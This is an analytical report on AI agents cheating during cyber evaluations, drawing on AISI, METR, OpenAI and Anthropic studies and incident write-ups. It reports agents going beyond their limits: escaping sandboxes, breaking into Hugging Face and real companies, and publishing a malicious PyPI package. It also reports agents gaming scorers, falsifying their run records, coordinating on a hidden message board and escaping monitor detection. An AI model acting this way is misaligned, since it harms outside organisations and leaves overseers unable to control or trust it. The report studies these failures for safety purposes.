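The broader scores for the two Mythos models come from Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, which are the same models with more safeguards. Astra and Sol score almost the same on the composite index, but Astra scores 12 points higher on ExploitGym. Opus 5 scores slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the index but 6 points lower on ExploitGym.

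Across the five models, ExploitGym scores have a correlation of about −0.35 with the composite index and +0.34 with Terminal-Bench. Both figures are weak evidence because there are so few models, all near the frontier. But the sign depends on the measure of general ability, so researchers using different measures could easily reach opposite conclusions. Over a wider range of models, general and cyber ability clearly rise together, since no weak model comes close to these scores.

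Specialised models offer a cleaner comparison. OpenAI built GPT-5.5-Cyber on top of GPT-5.5, so the two share most of their training. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports ExploitGym scores of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95% for GPT-5.5. A developer can evidently raise cyber skill substantially without building a generally stronger model, although some of the difference may come from fewer refusals. Raising general capability without also raising cyber skill looks harder, if AISI is right that hacking gains are a by-product of broader progress.

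### Cyber skill and unprompted cheating

No study published by early December 2026 appears to separate the effect of cyber skill on unprompted cheating from the effect of general capability. AISI has recorded unprompted cheating in its hacking tests, but the models it compared differ in cyber skill, general capability and training.

Existing results count against the simplest claim, that better hackers cheat more. Mythos Preview produced ten times as many of the required exploits as Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, yet it cheated less on Anthropic's impossible coding problems. Sol and Astra differ even more on the overreach test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and included decoy targets in the surrounding security systems that an agent could attack instead of solving the task. Sol went after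 the decoys in about half the runs, while Astra never did and still solved some tasks legitimately.

However, neither comparison isolates the effect of cyber skill. OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions, and that training could easily have outweighed any effect of its greater skill. An agent can cheat on an impossible coding problem by editing a test, so hacking expertise gives it little advantage there.

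Cyber skill should matter more where only difficult exploits remain. Suppose two models are equally willing to cheat on an impossible task, and each uses 10% of the exploits it finds. If the exploit is obvious and both models find it in 95% of runs, both cheat in 9.5% of runs. In a well-protected environment, the weaker hacker might find an exploit in 2% of runs and the stronger one in 40%, so they would cheat in 0.2% and 4% of runs. A study that used only obvious exploits would miss this twentyfold difference.

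Researchers could properly test whether skill or willingness explains cheating by giving GPT-5.5 and its specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, the same tasks outside security. Some tasks would have an obvious exploit, and others would have one that takes hacking skill to use. If GPT-5.5-Cyber cheated more only where the exploit was difficult, skill would be the likely cause. If it cheated more on both kinds of task, its extra training had probably made it more willing to cheat.

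The result would still need careful interpretation, because security training can also change what a model is willing to do. A developer may train such a model to accept requests that a general model would refuse, or to be stricter about its limits. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained both to find exploitable flaws and to stay within the scope that researchers set. If that model cheated less than Astra, greater hacking skill would probably not be the reason.

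## Cheating in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI published the study that comes closest to comparing unprompted cheating with hacking skill. AISI searched for cheating in the capture-the-flag tests it gives new models. It had already measured the hacking skill of four of the five models.

### What AISI counted

Agents are supposed to hack in these tests, so AISI had to distinguish permitted hacking from cheating. Each task has a scope and a set of rules, and a shortcut that violates either counts as cheating. For example, if a task asks for a hidden string on a practice web server, the agent is allowed to break into that server. Breaking into the computer that hosts it is cheating, even if that takes more skill, and so is copying a published solution.

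AISI counted both attempted and successful cheating, and did not prompt the models to cheat. When AISI asked the models about their runs, they often described forbidden actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task.

These choices greatly affect the rate. NIST's examples from its own hacking tests are of cheating that worked, such as finding walkthroughs online. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in about 0.3% of its records for Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises. Kouremetis's own audit of Cybench found attempts in 33.0% of runs when no rule forbade them. Much of the difference is probably because the audit counted failed attempts and those runs had no rule against cheating.

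AISI used a language model as a monitor to find the cheating. The monitor read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, and labelled both the whole run and individual steps. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had identified, to estimate how much it missed. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds. They are lower bounds only if the monitor misses more runs with cheating than it wrongly flags runs without cheating.

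Missed cases are a bigger problem for comparisons, because the monitor may catch some models more easily than others. AISI had full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models, but not of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes, and it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. To illustrate with made-up catch rates, if the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.4's cheating but only 60% of Opus 4.7's, detected rates of 14.1% and 9.1% would both correspond to true rates between 15% and 16%, and most of the gap would come from the monitor.

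### The five rates

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 per model. The Decoder gives a count of 67 cheating runs for GPT-5.4, and the other counts here follow from the published rates:

| Model | Runs with detected cheating | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% | 11.0% to 17.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% | 9.6% to 15.6% |
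| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% | 8.5% to 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% | 6.5% to 11.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% | 5.4% to 10.2% |

The intervals allow for the luck of the draw in a limited number of runs. For GPT-5.4, the standard error is

√(0.141 × 0.859 / 475) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, and about twice that on either side gives the 95% interval.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the 475 runs are independent. AISI normally runs recent models five times on each of its suite's 95 tasks, which makes 475 runs. Runs on the same task are likely to have similar outcomes, for instance if the solution is easy to find online. In the extreme case where all five runs on a task always had the same outcome, the data would be equivalent to only 95 independent runs, and the margin for GPT-5.4 would grow from about 3 points to about 7.

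METR had detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model in its own setup. In AISI's tests, the older GPT-5.4 cheated most and Sol came second, but the difference between them is well within the margin of error.

Models from different developers also tended to cheat in different ways. According to The Decoder's reading of AISI's chart, the GPT models mostly attacked systems other than the target and searched the internet, with Sol searching the most. The Claude models tended to get around sandbox restrictions, and Mythos Preview also had a high rate of violations outside the main categories. Models often tried several methods across the tests, and sometimes more than one in a single run. The overall cheating rate therefore combines exploits that may require hacking skill, such as attacking another system, with others that require almost none, such as searching for a solution.

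In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems from an outside service and set off a security alert.

### Cheating rates beside hacking skill

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's pass rates on expert-level hacking tasks for every model in the study except Sol. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing such scores to make sure cheating hasn't inflated them. In Kouremetis's audit, GPT-5.4 cheated on eight of the ten tasks it passed when it had no rule against cheating.

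| Model | Expert tasks passed | Cheating rate | Cheating rate ÷ expert failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 11.4% | 0.40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 7.8% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 14.1% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 9.1% | 0.18 |

Across these four models, the rank correlation between pass rate and cheating rate is 0. A value of 1 would mean that models with higher pass rates always cheated more, and −1 that they always cheated less. Within each developer's pair, the stronger model cheated less. GPT-5.5's pass rate on the expert tasks was 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's, and Mythos Preview's was 20 points higher than Opus 4.7's.

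Neither decline is statistically reliable. GPT-5.5's cheating rate was 2.7 points below GPT-5.4's, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points, and Mythos Preview's was 1.3 points below Opus 4.7's, with a margin of error of about 3.5. The true rates could be equal, or the stronger model in each pair could cheat slightly more.

Four models are also too few to establish a correlation. There are 24 ways to order them, so two unrelated rankings have a 1-in-12 chance of agreeing perfectly or being exactly reversed. Even a perfect correlation would fall short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. A correlation of 0 can't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

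The ranking by skill is also uncertain. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, while AISI later reported 68.6%. The earlier figure would put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 and lower the rank correlation from 0 to −0.4. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both models as close to the limit of what the suite can measure. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5, which also suggests that Mythos was the stronger hacker. But adding Sol as the most skilled of the five would raise the correlation from 0 to 0.2.

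### Whether stronger models merely got stuck less

The last column of the table divides each model's cheating rate by its failure rate on expert tasks, which roughly adjusts for how often the model got stuck. By this measure, the stronger model in each pair cheated more, and the rank correlation between cheating and skill rises from 0 to 0.8.

This adjustment is crude because the cheating runs appear to cover the whole suite, while the failures are on its hardest tasks, and because some agents cheat on tasks they could have solved. But it shows that AISI's flat trend is compatible with the displacement hypothesis, that newer models cheat less only because they get stuck less. AISI could test this hypothesis by publishing cheating rates for each difficulty level, or for the tasks that every model failed.

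Kouremetis's audit, which covers more models, also found no systematic relationship between capability and cheating. Across its 22 models, the correlation between skill, measured by honest solves under the strictest prompt, and cheating when there was no rule is about 0.2. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6, so cheating may still rise modestly with skill.

The rule makes a large difference to the trend within a developer. These are the shares of the 23 tasks on which five of the models attempted to cheat:

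| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Strict rule with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |

Each successive release of the three Opus models cheated more when nothing forbade it and less under a plain rule against it. Kouremetis ran each task only once per prompt and warns that differences of up to four tasks, or about 17 points, could be due to chance. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.8, both the rise and the fall exceed that margin, though the fall only barely does. Newer Opus models seem more willing to look up a solution, but also more likely to obey when told not to.

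AISI's tasks always had rules, so the plain-rule column is the closest match to them. GPT-5.5 cheated less than GPT-5.4 both in that column and in AISI's tests. An evaluator who left out the rule could have reported that cheating rises steeply with capability among Anthropic's models.

### The case that training shapes the rate

AISI believes that training, including alignment training, substantially shapes how often a model cheats. The best support for this in its own data comes from comparing models of similar skill. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview passed similar shares of the expert tasks, as did GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. In each pair, OpenAI's model cheated about one and a half times as often as Anthropic's.

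Across all runs, the cheating rate was 12.7% for OpenAI's three models and 8.4% for Anthropic's two. The 4.3-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 2.5 points, though that margin would be wider if runs resemble one another. The two developers' models also cheated in different ways when given the same opportunities, which suggests that each developer's models have learned their own habits.

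AISI inferred the role of training without varying it. The developers' models also differ in how much reasoning they write and perhaps in how well the monitor catches them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide better evidence, because they compared four pairs of open models before and after RL and found that exploitation increased in every pair. The swings in the Opus results also favour AISI's reading, because a sentence in the prompt can only change what a model is willing to do, not what it is able to do, and training largely determines how the model responds to such a sentence.

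### How harm could grow at a constant rate

AISI warns that stronger models' cheating may be more damaging and harder to detect. To illustrate the damage, suppose agents cheat in 12% of 1,000 runs, or 120 runs. If one in 100 of those attempts does serious damage, there will be about one damaging attempt. If better hacking skill raises that to one in 20, there will be six, even though the cheating rate hasn't changed.

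AISI has good evidence that AI models' hacking skill is growing. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview later improved faster than the trend predicted.

The cheating study gives weaker evidence on whether stronger models are harder to catch. When asked about their cheating, the models said it was wrong less than half the time, and Sol's written reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. These results show that questioning a model and reading its reasoning are unreliable checks, but not that they become less reliable as models become more capable. Opus 4.7, which left the fewest traces of cheating in its reasoning, was the weakest hacker of the four models with pass rates.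 In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gave more direct support, reporting that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening.

A later AISI test supports the warning about damage. AISI designed the test after its *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a hacking test in late July. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult hacking tasks in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every system, so nothing real was at risk. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

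The most serious action was trying to put malicious code into an outside open-source project. GPT-5.5 never tried this, while Sol did in 6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29%. In the July study, GPT-5.5 and Sol had cheated at almost the same rate. The tests are too different to combine, but together their results are consistent with AISI's view that the rate of cheating is steady while the attempts are becoming more serious.

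Part of the increase may be due to skill alone. Many runs ended before the most serious step because the model couldn't create the account it needed, so a more capable model would get further even if it were no more willing to attack. The AISI team also thinks Astra may sometimes have attacked because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Results for GPT-5.5 come from fewer scenarios than those for the other two models.

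OpenAI's test with decoy targets had ranked Sol and Astra in the opposite order. The results may conflict partly because the tests differed in how clearly their instructions set limits. AISI added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios where Astra had overstepped most often in early testing. Astra attacked outside targets in 26 of 50 runs before the change and 4 of 49 after it.

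Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs in those scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply was an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its chain of thought that no person had written it.

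## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into real systems, unlike GPT-6 Astra, which attacked only systems that AISI had simulated. OpenAI was running an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents turn known flaws into working attacks. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find solutions or learn how to pass off fake ones.

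OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, which it summarises in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but all the agents could install software from the same package server inside OpenAI. In May, during training, an agent missing a file left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

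OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this three times before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents took administrator control of the package server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. It also blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. The leaders handling the outage didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

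Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July. Late that evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on the rebuilt server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 9 July, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal credentials, and that afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a production server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of internal data.

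Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI began to suspect its agents only after an alert on 19 July showed that agents had also broken into its internal research systems. Some of those agents ran a different internal model, related to Astra, and regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI connected the two intrusions on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day.

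### The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol

The research model drove most of the attack. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved used this model and about 5% used Sol. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The agents using Sol mostly followed the others. One repeated an exploit that other agents had developed, but Hugging Face's access controls stopped the agent from getting much further. Another copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset.

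The 95% figure doesn't measure how likely each model's agents were to take part, because OpenAI hasn't published how many of the tens of thousands of agents it launched used each model. If 95% of them used the research model, agents using either model would have been equally likely to take part.

OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main message board and gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, of which 122, or 10%, came from Sol. As a rough estimate, if Sol supplied 10% of the agents on the board but only 5% of the roughly 700 attackers, about 29% of its agents there joined the attack, compared with about 62% of the research model's. This gap is consistent with the research model's training having made it more likely to join, but Sol's agents may have had less time left. Hacking skill could also explain some of the difference, since models of similar scale don't necessarily have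 similar skill.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden string for any ExploitGym task without attacking the target. They didn't think this would be enough, because some had read the ExploitGym paper and they expected the scorer to check the record of each run and reject a string obtained in the wrong way.

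Most of their effort therefore went into fooling the scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held the scorer's code, or records of other runs that would show how it worked. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
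| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or records. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because most agents mentioned both aims and someone else's run could help with either.

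The agents were wrong about the scorer, which in OpenAI's version of the benchmark checked only the string. They could have submitted the string on the first night and received full marks, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. An evaluator who looked only for unearned points would have recorded the simple trick with the string and missed the intrusion.

ExploitGym told agents to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. In Kouremetis's audit, a similar warning cut cheating by about three-quarters. In this incident, many agents responded to the warning by trying to hide what they had done. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed clear interest in altering the record of their own run. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified commands, though all the ones METR found were small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automated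 scorer rather than people, and they did not try to disguise their chain of thought.

Misunderstanding of the task doesn't explain the attack well. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. In the transcripts they checked for this, the investigators found no agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of the task. The exact prompt could still matter, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In AISI's later test, adding one line about scope stopped most of Astra's attacks on outside targets.

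### What the investigators could and couldn't see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of these agents had attacked Hugging Face. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, covering just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

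OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published account, though METR says it noted any cuts that mattered to its conclusions. The researchers weren't asked to examine the models' training, OpenAI's safeguards or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also couldn't run the research model themselves.

They had too much material to read, so they relied on Sol to analyse most of it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and its summaries were sometimes wrong or too charitable. One summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively when it submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classifications of motive, which depend on Sol's judgement.

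The biggest obstacle to explaining why agents joined is the lack of a comparison group. OpenAI chose most of the transcripts because the agents had used the message board, so the researchers couldn't compare these agents with others that received the same tasks and never looked for a way out.

### Unsolved tasks and long runs

OpenAI's own figures help fill that gap. Before the incident, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

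(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is the clearest sign from a real incident that agents look for exploits when they are stuck. But the ratio partly reflects how long the agents ran. An agent stops once it solves its task, so one that can't solve it has more time to come across the board.

The unsolved tasks also aren't necessarily the impossible ones. ExploitGym estimates that about 270 to 360 of its tasks can't be done with the assigned flaw. OpenAI's models had failed at only 198, perhaps because the benchmark's grader also accepted strings that agents had obtained through other flaws.

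OpenAI also found that an agent's chance of using the board and joining the attack could rise with the number of reasoning tokens it had. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the incident primarily to agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning. Some had reasoning budgets far larger than those in OpenAI's products, and many ran for several days.

A bigger budget could have this effect without making an agent more inclined to cheat. If a stuck agent has a 2% chance of finding the board in each hour of work, the chance that it has found it is about 10% after 5 hours and about 64% after 50 hours.

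After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when a model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software used in production instead of the lighter prompts used in research. The model's hacking skill was the same in both setups, so the drop must have come mostly from a change in its willingness to compromise infrastructure or in how it interpreted its limits.

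The experiments were preliminary, and "could" suggests that the 100-fold reduction was among the better results. A 100-fold reduction would lower the rate at which Sol attacked decoy targets from 48% to just under 0.5%. That is low for a single agent, but 20,000 agents would still make nearly 100 attempts.

### How one agent's discovery served hundreds

The attack depended on a series of discoveries by different agents. One found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Another reproduced the method and posted it for everyone, and a third found out how to run commands. On 11 July, the share of the board's active agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours.

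A made-up example shows how much sharing can add. Suppose an intrusion takes three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out each one. A lone agent has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three. Even among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that any of them succeeds is only about 0.1%. If the agents share each step as soon as someone finds it, the group is almost certain to succeed, because the chance that all 1,200 miss a given step is

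0.99^1200 ≈ 0.000006.

The real gain would be smaller, since copies of the same model probably miss many of the same exploits. But sharing can still raise f, the exploit-rate formula's term for the chance of finding an exploit, from almost 0 to nearly 1 without any agent becoming more skilled.

The board also let agents continue one another's work. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the second agent organised hundreds of others. Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. An agent normally stops running when it submits its work, so it can't learn how the scorer works. Several agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they stopped running. One of these attempts revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

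METR believes the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But the agents also overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and made confident but wrong predictions. By 13 July, they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

### Cheating that spreads

Contact with other agents can also make an agent more willing to cheat. Sumer Vaid tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using programming problems with one faulty test. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate submitted in the previous round and whether it was accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

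That rise can't have come from copying, because the file was still empty. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated.

In other experiments in the study, cheating did spread. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and rejecting the cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

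Both effects have parallels in the July incident. The agents' false beliefs about the scorer shaped what they tried, and most agents joined the attack soon after others had made progress. OpenAI describes one agent that had paused because attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Astra later treated an automated reply similarly.

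The July incident differs from Vaid's experiments in two ways. Passing a faulty test takes little skill, so Vaid's agents mainly spread the willingness to cheat. The agents on the message board also shared credentials and working exploits, which made them more able to attack as well as more willing. Vaid also compared agents with and without cheating teammates, whereas nobody has repeated the July tests without the message board.

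### Hacking skill or the conditions of the test

On one reading, hacking skill turned a common form of cheating, looking up answers, into an intrusion. Many agents do this when they can. Claude Opus 4.8 did it in most of its successful SWE-bench Pro runs, where it had web access. OpenAI had blocked that access, but its agents regained a way to look up answers by exploiting zero-day vulnerabilities, first in the package server and then in Hugging Face's software. When the agents in *Coding or Cheating?* couldn't get the official fix, they searched the computer they were on and found nothing.

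On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents couldn't open some online files that its spreadsheet task required, so it tried to get internet access through the package server and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. Their motives were much the same, so the later agents succeeded because they could do more, partly through what agents had learned from one another. Not every step took rare skill, however, since the first Hugging Face credentials were already exposed on the public internet.

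On the other reading, the test conditions were decisive. OpenAI gave agents very large budgets and tasks they couldn't solve, and ran them without its production prompts, cyber safeguards or chain-of-thought monitors. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company has since made its monitors better at catching this sort of behaviour. But even without better monitoring, staff had already seen the message board in use, and they let the tests continue.

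*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls these missed warnings by far the biggest failure. It also notes that OpenAI's summary says early signals "should" have led to an earlier response, while its technical report says only that they "could" have.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The critique disputes this, arguing that large sets of tasks will always include some impossible ones, that developers deliberately train models to be persistent, and that security mistakes are bound to happen. The point about tasks is convincing, given the creators' own estimate for ExploitGym, but the argument is less convincing as a reason to discount the conditions behind the incident, because OpenAI could have run its monitors and acted on the June alert.

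The two readings are compatible because the causes multiply. Suppose 4,000 agents are stuck on their tasks. In a research setup, half are willing to leave their sandboxes, and in a production setup only 0.5% are. A weaker hacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and a stronger one has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of escapes is then:

| Setup | Weaker hacker | Stronger hacker |
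|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.2 | 20 |
| Production | 0.002 | 0.2 |

With these invented numbers, agents escape often only when they are good at hacking and their safeguards are weak. The model that is better at hacking escapes as often in the production setup as the weaker one does in the research setup, so a developer whose models keep getting better at hacking would need ever stricter safeguards to keep the risk constant. An average of 0.2 escapes still means about an 18% chance that at least one agent gets out, and if agents can share what they find, one escape may let others follow.

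The incident is much better evidence of how serious cheating can become than of whether stronger models cheat more often. To separate the effect of a model's skill from the effect of the conditions it ran under, OpenAI would have to run a weaker model with the same tasks, budgets and safeguards, and rerun the research model on tasks it could solve. OpenAI is unlikely to rerun the research model soon, because it has deactivated and encrypted the model and told METR that even its own researchers couldn't use it.

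## Claude models that attacked real systems during tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July it stopped its hacking tests and began reviewing old transcripts. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and it found a fourth in August. Anthropic then simulated these situations to test which of eight Claude models would do the same.

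### Four incidents in seven runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three cases, which Anthropic found by searching 141,006 test runs. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in a first pass and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes all four cases, which involved seven runs.

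A useful rate would be the share of runs with a working internet connection in which a model attacked a real system. Neither total is a count of runs with a working connection, so dividing seven by either would give a tiny rate that doesn't measure this.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks built by the security company Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, and each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

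In the earliest case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the test software kept it running, and it tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information. It treated the machine as part of the exercise, and considered the possibility that the owner was uninvolved in only 1% of its reasoning passages.

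Claude Opus 4.7 accounts for four of the seven runs. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and it attacked the real company after making no progress against the target. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. It reasoned that a company reachable from the exercise must be part of it.

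An internal research model, roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In the case that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, and it interpreted most later signs of a real internet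 as part of that simulation.

Claude mostly got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, and it reached the internet through a connection that was already open. This took less skill than OpenAI's agents showed in July, when they used zero-day vulnerabilities. Many recent models could have done the same as Claude, so the incidents are mainly evidence about its willingness to attack real systems.

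Three of the four models were stuck when they attacked outside systems, which fits the pattern in the coding studies. Mythos 5, which carried out the most serious of the four attacks, wasn't stuck. It settled on its plan within about the first 70 of its 1,881 actions, after reading a document in the exercise that suggested the route. Anthropic thinks this route might have been the intended solution if the package repository had been simulated.

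In July, Anthropic suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the newest of the three models it then knew about had stopped. Its later experiments weakened that evidence. When researchers replayed the research model's run from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never have stopped.

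### AISI's incident of July 2026

On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test that compared two simulated networks. Agents had taken what AISI calls unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. These are the counts for the 122 runs:

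| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

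The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so this was not a sandbox escape. None tried to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. The incident therefore gives no evidence about whether these models could get past a barrier. It does show that an agent may go well beyond its task when no barrier stops it and nobody has told it to leave outsiders alone.

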